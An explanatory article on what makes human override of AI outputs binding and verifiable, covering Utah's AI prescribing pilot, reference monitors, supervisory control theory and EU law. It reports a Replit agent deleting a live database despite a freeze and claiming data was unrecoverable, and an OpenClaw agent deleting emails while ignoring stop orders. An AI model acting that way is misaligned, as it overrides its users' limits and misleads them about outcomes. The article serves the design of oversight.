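# Binding human override of AI outputs and how to verify it

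## What does it mean for a person to override an AI output?

A human override is a person's decision that stops or changes what an AI system would otherwise bring about. Lenders, hospitals, public agencies and software firms now use AI models to score applicants, propose treatments, release payments and change code. The operators of these systems often say that a human can overrule the AI, and the law sometimes requires this. That assurance can mean that nothing happens until a person agrees, or only that a person can object while the system carries on as before. Its value depends on whether the person's decision is binding and whether anyone besides the operator can verify that.

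### Output and effect: a prescription in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved software from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions under physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The software scores the acne, weighs the score against the history and picks one of eight topical medicines (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*).

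Physicians review this work in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and it reaches the patient only after they approve it. From then until the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

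An output is anything an AI model produces, such as a score, a text, a recommendation or a proposed action. Here, the software's output at every stage is a proposed prescription. The effect is what happens in the world because of the output. In this case, a pharmacist fills the prescription and the patient puts the cream on her face. The stages differ only in what a reviewer (the person assigned to confirm, correct or reject outputs) can do between the output and the effect.

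A little arithmetic shows how much that matters. To move up a stage the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement between software and physicians. Suppose it just meets the agreement target, with one prescription per patient. Physicians then dispute five of the first hundred prescriptions, and none of the five goes out. At the same rate they dispute twenty of the next four hundred, and all twenty have gone out before a physician looks. In the last stage a thousand prescriptions would include fifty that a physician would dispute, of which a 10% sample catches five on average. (A disputed prescription need not be a harmful one; acne creams are a mild case, which is partly why the company began with them.)

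Results from an earlier Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, give some idea of what physicians catch when they review AI outputs beforehand. Over the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software proposed and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A physician who has to approve a renewal first can hold it back until a blood test is done, but if the review happens afterwards, the renewal has already gone out. This difference was a major issue in a dispute that spring, when eleven of the fourteen members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied to the letter. TechTarget reports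 that the state's answer included the point that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, which was true only of the first phase.

### Gates and switches

People usually describe such differences by saying that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop", but these phrases are ambiguous. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use "in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose replacing these spatial terms with a causal test based on what would have happened without the person.

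Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of that process can effectively produce a decision without her contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run produces a decision without her, but in some possible run she steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides the decision or the process itself. They call the first position a gate, where an output has no effect until a person decides, and the second a switch, where an output takes effect unless a person intervenes.

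The test separates two adjacent levels of an older automation scale. The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the ten-level scale in 2000. It runs from a human working unaided to a computer acting without regard to the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more equal step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind, from a gate to a switch.

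One payment screen holds each payment until a reviewer clicks "approve". An otherwise identical screen sends each payment after sixty seconds unless she clicks "stop". If she is attentive, both screens produce the same results. If she goes to lunch, the first sends no payments and the second sends all of them.

Sometimes a reviewer watches, sees nothing wrong and does not intervene. If the output needs her endorsement to take effect, she is a gate, even if her click has become routine. If it doesn't, her silence makes no causal difference to that output, which would have gone through without her. Baum and Laux still think such watching matters, because she would have intervened if the output had been faulty, and much of good supervision consists of this readiness. But the readiness leaves no mark on the outputs that pass, so someone who inspects only those outputs cannot tell whether a vigilant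 reviewer was watching or nobody was.

Timing also matters. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when a person can intervene before a given output takes effect, and asynchronous when a person reviews it later and can only change how the system treats future cases. A nightly batch review is still synchronous if it happens before the outputs are released, however long the delay. Baum and Laux also describe anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits in advance and can revise them once they see how the system behaves.

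In Utah, the first stage is a gate. The second and third stages are neither a gate nor a switch for the prescription under review, because it has already gone to the pharmacy. A physician who finds a mistake can still contact the patient or get the software corrected. The short list of permitted medicines looks like the anticipatory kind of override. The company must follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties must agree in writing to any change to the proposal.

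Even this sorting depends on where one sets the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The same driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for the route and at most a setter of thresholds for the brakes. Utah's later stages also have a gate that covers only some decisions. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), certain cases still go to a physician before any prescription, and the software may not advance a stage if it has missed even one "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and whom a physician should see at once. The physician's gate therefore protects only the patients whom the software recognises as needing it. A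 claim that there is a human in the loop is incomplete unless it specifies which decision and which cases it covers.

The causal test also doesn't cover how the reviewer reaches her view, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension to capture this. A judge who reads a risk score next to the case file can form her own opinion without the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an AI-generated overlay could not form the same judgment without it. Both are gates, but only the judge is much of an independent check, and even she may rely too much on the score (automation bias).

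### Advisory and binding

The distinction between a gate and a switch concerns what happens when the person makes no decision. The causal definitions leave open what happens when she does make one. An override is binding if the person's decision determines whether, and in what form, an output takes effect, regardless of what the model does. It is advisory if the system receives the decision but need not carry it out.

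A gate may not be binding. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes how some automated systems include a human as a formality, without being designed to respect that person's judgment. Such a system may well still stop and wait for the person's response. The two distinctions are therefore independent, and combining them gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the reviewer is silent | If the reviewer says no | Example |
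|---|---|---|---|
| Binding gate | No effect | The output never takes effect | A prescription goes to the pharmacy only after a physician approves it, and a refusal cancels it |
| Advisory gate | No effect | The output can still take effect later | A sign-off in which a rejection only returns the item to the queue, to come up again until someone approves |
| Binding switch | The output takes effect | The output never takes effect | A payment leaves after an hour unless a clerk cancels it, and a cancelled payment stays cancelled |
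| Advisory switch | The output takes effect | The output takes effect anyway | A "disagree" button that files a comment while the payment proceeds |

An advisory gate meets the definition of a human in the loop, because nothing passes without an approval. But a rejected item can come back any number of times until someone approves it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad item with probability *p* each time it comes up, independently of earlier rounds. The chance that it gets through within *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, that is 5% after one round, about 40% after ten and about 64% after twenty. Real reviewers may remember an item or grow tired of it, so the true chance could be lower or higher, but more rounds can only increase it.

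A binding override has to be final against the AI system, but another person can still reverse it. If a senior physician reads a colleague's refusal to approve a prescription and reverses it, one human decision has replaced another, and the override was still binding. But if the software submits the same prescription again and a second physician approves it as a new case, unaware of the refusal, the override was not binding, because nobody reconsidered the first physician's decision.

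The phrase "in what form" matters as well, because a reviewer may have full power to refuse an output but none to correct it. A physician who wants a weaker cream can then only reject the proposal and hope for a better one, so any correction she suggests is advisory even though her refusal is binding. In the company's account of Utah's first stage, quoted by ABC News, physicians approve prescriptions before they go out. The account covers only approval, and whether the physicians' review is binding depends on what happens after a refusal.

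### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood would call part of this control and part of it oversight. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for policy and governance or for measures taken after the event, and it often works through detection, repair or incentives for next time. They borrow the distinction partly from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do. Oversight still needs some control if it is meant to prevent anything. By this standard, Utah's pilot begins with control and moves to oversight once the software issues prescriptions directly.

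Baum and Laux use "oversight" differently. Their human overseer is someone prepared and positioned to monitor a running system and intervene when necessary. They treat a person who must click "approve" on every case as part of the process, not as its overseer. A report of "human oversight" could therefore mean a real-time veto or an audit three weeks later, depending on the writer's definition. Asking whether the person's decision comes before the output's effect, and whether it determines that effect, avoids the dispute over definitions.

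### Verifiable

A claim about an override is verifiable if someone who does not trust the operator can check it, from records or by tests. Utah's office receives monthly reports from the company, which include figures such as the number of patients served and any outcomes it has observed, according to the office's director, Zach Boyd, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These reports inform the state, but the company supplies the figures itself, so someone who does not trust it cannot verify its claims from the reports alone.

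Utah has added some outside checks. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a new network of third-party evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement lets the company share data with auditors the office has vetted, with patients' identities removed from individual records. An auditor can recalculate the agreement rate from this data, but matching a record to what a pharmacy dispensed would be harder.

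The prescription itself establishes less than it seems to. The company's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times*, as relayed by HealthDay, that each one carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. Holland & Knight add that the record marks the prescription as AI-initiated and gives the overseeing prescriber's national identification number. A pharmacist can therefore see that software was involved and who is answerable, but she cannot tell from the name whether that clinician approved the prescription, will review it later or will never see it. A physician could test whether a refusal takes effect by refusing a dummy prescription and checking whether it still reaches the pharmacy.

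Checks on records rely on logs, hashes and digital signatures. A log is a file to which a system adds an entry for each event, in order, but which it doesn't read when deciding what to do next. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from data so that, in practice, any change to the data produces a different string. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign exactly that data. A clinician's name can appear on a prescription she never saw, but her digital signature on it would at least require somebody to have used her key on that exact text.

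## What makes an override binding on the system?

Suppose a public agency uses an AI model to assess claims for housing benefit. The model reads each claim and outputs "pay" or "refuse" with a short reason. A refusal takes effect when the agency's software sends the claimant a letter and closes the claim. The agency promises to refuse a claim only if a human reviewer has decided to refuse it. Whether it can keep that promise depends on how its engineers connect the reviewer to the software.

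### Three ways to connect the reviewer

In the first design, the reviewer reads the proposed refusal and writes a note, such as "The missing payslip arrived on Tuesday, so pay this claim." The software adds the note to the model's input and carries out the final decision that the model outputs. This override is advisory, because the note is only more text for the model to process. If the reviewer objects to 500 refusals in a year and the model's decision matches her note 99% of the time, five people are still refused despite her objection, and nobody can say in advance which five.

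In the second design, the software holds each refusal for 48 hours and then sends it unless the reviewer clicks "stop". The click is a switch that acts directly on the software that sends the letters, so the model has no influence on the result. The override is binding for every refusal the reviewer reaches in time. But if the model proposes 400 refusals a day and the office can read only 300, 100 letters a day go out unread. A letter also goes out if a network fault loses the reviewer's click.

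In the third design, called a gate, the software sends a refusal only if it finds a reviewer's decision to refuse that claim. The hundred unread refusals are not sent, and if a reviewer's click is lost, the letter is delayed. The agency could say of all three designs that a human can overrule the AI, but only with the third can it keep that promise as worded.

### Why an instruction to a model is advisory

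The first design seems weak in theory, but many people rely on it when they use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. They tell the agent to ask before it acts, and it usually does.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. (The OECD's incident database entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), calls the loss permanent, which conflicts with Lemkin's account.) The freeze told the agent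 what Lemkin wanted but did not remove its access to the live database.

The second incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta. She gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting messages. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it went on issuing commands. She ran to the computer hosting the agent. It stopped only when she killed all its processes, she wrote in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). This account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

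Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it waited for her approval as instructed. She attributes the failure to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the agent compresses earlier text to make room, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the compressed text no longer contained her instruction. She called trusting the small test a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

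Compaction would explain why the agent stopped asking for approval, but it explains less well why Yue's later messages failed, since those were new. The model may have received them and carried on, or they may have sat in a queue behind the running task. Yue couldn't have told which from her phone, and either way her order to stop depended on the agent to carry it out.

In both incidents, people wrote the limit on the model's actions into its input. Such an instruction makes the desired output more likely but doesn't rule out others. A model that follows instructions more reliably would fail less often, perhaps rarely enough for the agency to accept the failures in minor decisions, but the override would still be advisory because the result would depend on what the model does. The command that finally stopped OpenClaw acted on the computer's processes, so it didn't depend on the model's output.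 After the deletions, the agent also produced an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again, but nothing enforced the promise.

### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force had to assume that one of them might write a program to get at the others' files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. For example, the list might allow a user to read a file but not change it.

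In the benefits system, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the mechanism protects the function that sends refusal letters. The list has one entry, which allows a refusal to go out if a reviewer has decided to refuse that claim. The component that makes this check is the enforcement point. Anderson requires that such a mechanism be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify.

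The first condition for a binding override, "always invoked", is that every path from output to effect must pass through the enforcement point. Anderson adds that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. Suppose the agency's engineers save time by exempting claims that the model labels "clearly ineligible". The model then determines which refusals a reviewer sees, so the agency's promise depends on the accuracy of that label.

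The second condition, "tamperproof", means that the model must not be able to alter the enforcement point. Both its program code and the data it relies on need protection. If the enforcement point checks a database for a "reviewed" mark, and the model can write to that part of the database, a mistaken entry by the model has the same effect as a reviewer's approval. The list of authorised reviewers and the clock in a timed veto need the same protection.

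Without the third requirement, that the checking mechanism be small enough for complete analysis and testing, nobody can know whether the first two hold. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write files, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was too large to meet the third requirement, since with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times.

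The same reasoning applies to an agency that relies on its model to follow the reviewer's notes. The model is then part of the enforcement point, and no one can analyse a large AI model completely. The check in the third design, by contrast, could be a few dozen lines of code that an engineer can read in full in an afternoon. The code would look up the claim, look for a reviewer's decision and then send or hold the letter.

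Even if a model has followed every reviewer's note for a year, that doesn't show that the override is binding. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups who test a system by trying to break in, for a similar reason. If they succeed, they have found a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

### A second route to refusal

Engineers may build a perfect gate and still miss a route around it. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, describes this failure exactly. In their 1987 paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, they studied systems that move from one event to the next, such as a machine that starts a job, finishes it or breaks down. They asked when a supervisor can keep such a system within a given set of rules.

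The theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost message. The supervisor tracks the sequence of events so far and determines which controllable events may come next. In the basic theory, it can prevent events but cannot make them happen.

For a single benefit claim, four events are enough:

- *propose*: the model proposes a refusal
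- *agree*: the reviewer decides to refuse the claim
- *reject*: the reviewer decides against refusal
- *issue*: the refusal goes out through the enforcement point

The supervisor enforces the promise, and *issue* is the only step it can prevent. The promise permits the sequences *propose, agree, issue* and *propose, reject*. It rules out *propose, issue* and *propose, reject, issue*.

Let *K* be the set of permitted sequences and *K̄* the set of all their beginnings, including the complete sequences. Let *L* be the set of all sequences that can physically occur, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. In their later survey, Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, state the controllability condition as

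*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

In words, take any beginning of a permitted sequence and add an event that the supervisor cannot prevent. If the result can physically occur, it must also be the beginning of a permitted sequence. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can restrict the system to exactly the sequences in *K* if and only if *K* meets this condition and contains all its own beginnings. (*K* must also contain at least one sequence, and all its sequences must be physically possible.)

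The third design passes because the only uncontrollable events that can follow *propose* are *agree* and *reject*, and the promise permits both. The only event that could break the promise is *issue*, which the enforcement point blocks until the reviewer agrees.

Suppose the agency also has an old program that runs each night and closes every claim the model has proposed refusing. Closing a claim stops the money just as a letter would, but the program isn't connected to the enforcement point, so the supervisor cannot prevent this fifth event, *close*. *Propose* begins a permitted sequence, and *close* can follow it before a reviewer decides. The sequence *propose, close* is a refusal without a human decision, so the condition fails and no supervisor can guarantee the promise. A quick reviewer might decide most claims before the program runs, which would make violations rarer but not prevent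 them all.

The obvious repair is to make the night program pass the enforcement point too, or to remove the program. A supervisor can sometimes also compensate for an action it can't block by intervening earlier. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze where the supervisor can shut every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The supervisor achieves this by shutting one animal in its starting room whenever the other leaves its own, so the door it can't shut does no harm.

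In the benefits system, the earlier event that the agency might block is the model's proposal. If the agency can prevent *propose*, it can keep its promise by never letting the model propose a refusal. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every set of permitted sequences has a unique largest subset that a supervisor can guarantee. Here, that subset contains only the sequence in which nothing happens. If the agency cannot prevent *propose* either, the subset is empty.

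A computer can check the condition for a system with finitely many states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, which is another reason to keep the enforcement point small. The theory also assumes that *L* describes the system correctly. If the engineers have forgotten the night program, *close* isn't in their description, and the design will pass the check but fail in practice. Someone therefore has to list every program that can close a claim, stop a payment or let a deadline pass.

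The timed veto can meet a weaker guarantee, that no refusal goes out if a reviewer has stopped it within 48 hours. Checking this guarantee requires treating the passage of time as an event. *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994) extends the theory and its controllability condition to such cases.

### Silence, repetition and authority

The third condition for a binding override is a stated default for when the reviewer says nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommend "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should act only if it has permission. The timed veto doesn't meet this standard, because it sends the letter unless the reviewer says "stop". The gate is fail-closed, which means that nothing takes effect when the required human decision is missing or the software cannot check it.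 If nobody states a default, the programmers may set one by accident. One program might halt when the review service doesn't respond, while another might log an error and continue.

Even "nothing takes effect" is ambiguous in the benefits office. People who already receive the benefit keep getting payments, but new claimants get no money while they wait, which may feel much like a refusal. The agency therefore has to specify, for each kind of claim, what continues until someone responds.

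Blocking a refusal doesn't pay the claim. Ramadge and Wonham's basic supervisor can prevent the refusal letter but cannot cause a payment. Golaszewski and Ramadge's *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* extended the theory to events that a controller can bring about. Similarly, a reviewer who changes a refusal to a payment is only giving advice unless she has a command that makes the software pay the claim.

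The fourth condition is that the model cannot undo the reviewer's decision or get past it by generating the output again. Otherwise, as with the resubmitted prescription, a second reviewer may unknowingly reverse a colleague's rejection, especially if the model now gives a different reason for refusing the claim. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense avoids this because what it permits depends on the whole sequence of past events, whereas a gate that checks only the latest proposal treats a repeated attempt as a first one. The software therefore has to attach the rejection to the claim, not just to the rejected text, and hold any later refusal until a person who has seen the rejection decides. The claimant's income may have changed since the rejection, but a person should judge whether that justifies a new decision.

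The fifth condition is that the reviewer has the authority to use the override. Suppose the software carries out every rejection, but office rules require a manager's consent for each one and the manager rarely gives it. The override then binds the software, but the manager controls it, probably without reading the claims. The reviewer also needs a working control within reach. Yue had the authority to stop an agent in her own inbox, but the only control that worked was on another machine. The enforcement point must also be able to identify who is deciding. Anderson noted that a reference monitor depends on reliable identification of all users but doesn't provide it.

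### Rules of conduct and enforcement outside the model

Some developers also try to train their models to respect human decisions. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must also stay within their authorised scope, leave their environment's restrictions in place and stop autonomous work when the authorisation expires. The companies and people who use the models cannot override these requirements. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that a model should abandon a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and that Microsoft would treat any violation of the code as a failure.

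When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet trained any model on it. The company planned to revise the draft after six weeks of public consultation and use the final version to guide its models from 2027. Training a model on that version would still make an override only advisory on its own, because an order to stop would depend on the model complying.

Such training can still help where enforcement is weak. An enforcement point covers only the routes that engineers have connected to it. If the benefits model has broad access to the agency's computers, it might come across the night program while looking for a way to clear its backlog. A model trained to stay within its scope is less likely to use that program.

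Training can also affect how a model stops. An enforcement point can cut off a file transfer halfway, but it doesn't determine what happens to the files already copied. Microsoft's planned evaluations cover 15 behaviours, and one scenario tests whether a system halts a transfer without reversing completed steps on its own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A model that reverses those steps after being told to stop is still acting. The published examples are synthetic conversations, so they probably reveal more about what a model writes when told to stop than about whether a real transfer ends.

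Replit took the other approach in response to the deleted database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, so that an agent working on a test copy could not reach the live data. If the separation holds, it protects the live data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data, which limit the damage afterwards, and a "planning-only" mode. That mode would be binding if it removes the agent's ability to run commands, but only advisory if it tells the agent not to run them.

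One of Microsoft's rules is that models should use only the access a task requires, a principle known as minimum privilege. A model can follow this rule itself, and an operator can also enforce it by granting no more access than that. Yue wanted suggestions about her email, so the agent needed permission only to read it. Without permission to delete, it would have left the inbox intact even if it lost her instruction. Some designs go further and withhold a cryptographic key that the action needs to run.

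Enforcement checks only that a decision exists, so it can't catch an unsound one. If the model gives a false reason for a refusal and the reviewer believes it, the gate will let the letter through. The agency needs enforcement to keep its promise about who decides, but it also needs a model that gives the reviewer honest, accurate information, which enforcement can't ensure.

### The cost of stopping when nobody answers

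A fail-closed gate needs enough people to review the decisions it holds. If each of the 400 proposed refusals a day in the earlier example takes six minutes to review, the work takes 40 hours a day, which requires seven reviewers at six hours each. If two of them fall ill, the other five can review only 300 claims a day. The backlog grows by 100 claims a day and reaches 2,000 after twenty working days. A new claim then waits nearly seven working days for a first review, and the claimant may have rent to pay. A fault in the enforcement point would also stop every refusal, including the correct ones.

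Delay also encourages people to find ways around the gate. *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on security principles, warns that users will bypass a protection mechanism that is too inconvenient. In the benefits office, reviewers might approve refusals in batches without reading them, or a manager might ask the engineers to exempt the "simple" cases. The exemption would deliberately create another unmediated route.

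Emergency exceptions may therefore be justified, particularly where waiting does more harm than a mistake would. The agency could let the software make a provisional payment on any new claim that has waited fourteen days without a decision. This wouldn't break the promise, which concerned only refusals. Some payments would go to people who don't qualify, and the agency might not recover all of that money. But a tenant who loses her home because of a wrongful delay may never get it back. Automatically refusing those claims would clear the backlog just as well, but claimants would suffer for the agency's staffing problem.

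An exception is harder to justify if its effect is irreversible and waiting is merely inconvenient. It also needs as much protection as the gate, because Anderson's reasoning about exempted programs implies that whatever can open the exception becomes part of the enforcement apparatus. If the model could declare an emergency, it could use its own output to remove the need for a reviewer. A person should therefore declare the emergency through the enforcement point, naming the effects it covers and setting an expiry time. The agency should also count these declarations to check whether the exception is open most days and has become the normal procedure.

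## What does the law accept as a real human decision?

The gate in the housing-benefit office checks that a reviewer has decided to refuse a claim, but not whether she read it. If the claimant sues, the outcome may depend on whether she did. Legislators and courts differ on what counts as a human decision. Some rules require only that a person could have intervened, while others require that a person actually decided, so the evidence an operator needs depends on which rule applies.

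### The EU AI Act: being able to override

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing claims for public benefits. Some fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which here would be the benefits agency.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

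Article 14(4) requires that people be able to do these things, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't require anyone to look at a given output before it takes effect. Of the three designs for the benefits office, the gate clearly lets the reviewer override a refusal. The 48-hour veto probably does too, at least for the refusals she has time to read. It's doubtful whether writing a note to the model does, because the model can still output a refusal after receiving her objection. The word "reverse" also allows an output to be corrected after it takes effect, which can be too late for the claimant.

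Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring a human who is able to override the output, not just one who is present. He reports a similar point in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, under which a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn its output.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also argues that regulators cannot observe this ability directly, and that the procedure they can observe, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained someone, is a poor proxy for it. He is right about paperwork, but an inspector could learn more from a dummy case, like the dummy prescription that a physician in Utah could refuse.

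### Two people and a log

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a fail-closed gate, so nobody may act on the match if a second checker is unavailable.

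The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 5% of false matches. Out of a thousand false matches, one checker would let through fifty, while two checkers whose mistakes were independent would let through two or three. But a false match usually looks like the wanted person, so both checkers will tend to go wrong on the same faces. If they always do, fifty still get through. The same can happen if the second checker sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it.

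The requirement for two separate checks does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself because the checks are inconvenient, but a legislature can exempt it. The exception is large because authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

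A separate provision turns the two confirmations into a recorded fact. Article 12(3), in the European Commission's *Article 12*, specifies the minimum that the logs of these systems must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) forbids anyone to act on a match until two people have confirmed it, and Article 12(3) lets an inspector find out from the log who they were. If the log holds fewer than two names, the inspector has good reason to think the deployer broke the rule.

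The list is short, though, and doesn't expressly include each checker's verdict, when it was given or what the checker had on screen. A log with two names could meet the minimum even if one of the checkers had rejected the match. A full decision record would also contain the result. Where a law has lifted the two-person rule, there may be no checker to record in the log.

Even then, police generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority under Article 26(10) when they use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. They can request it up to 48 hours after the search begins. A refusal is binding even if the search has already begun, and police must then stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. They also may not make any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

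### What deployers must do, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's general duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months.

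"Authority" is the hardest of these to show on paper. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, many deployers assume that an organisation chart is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, so the benefits office's chart would look normal even though every rejection there needs a manager's consent.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them just before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may limit individual requirements, including Article 14, if other EU law already protects people at least as well.

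The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged model under this exemption, so Article 14 may not cover a credit-scoring system that a bank buys in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The benefits agency has until then if it had its system before December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged.

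The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a European standard, prEN 18229-1, that is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft. Until it is final, providers have to work out for themselves what "override" requires of their software.

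### Data protection law: when a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

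Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". If any human click were enough, a company could avoid the article by hiring someone to press "confirm". The European data protection authorities closed this gap in their guidelines. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring meaningful human intervention, which must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

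Under the 48-hour veto, the reviewer in the benefits office could have stopped any given refusal, which may satisfy Article 14(4) of the AI Act. But the refusals that go out unread still seem to be solely automated, because a power to intervene does not make a decision human when nobody uses it in that case. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises such decisions and protects the claimants.

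The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its general method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

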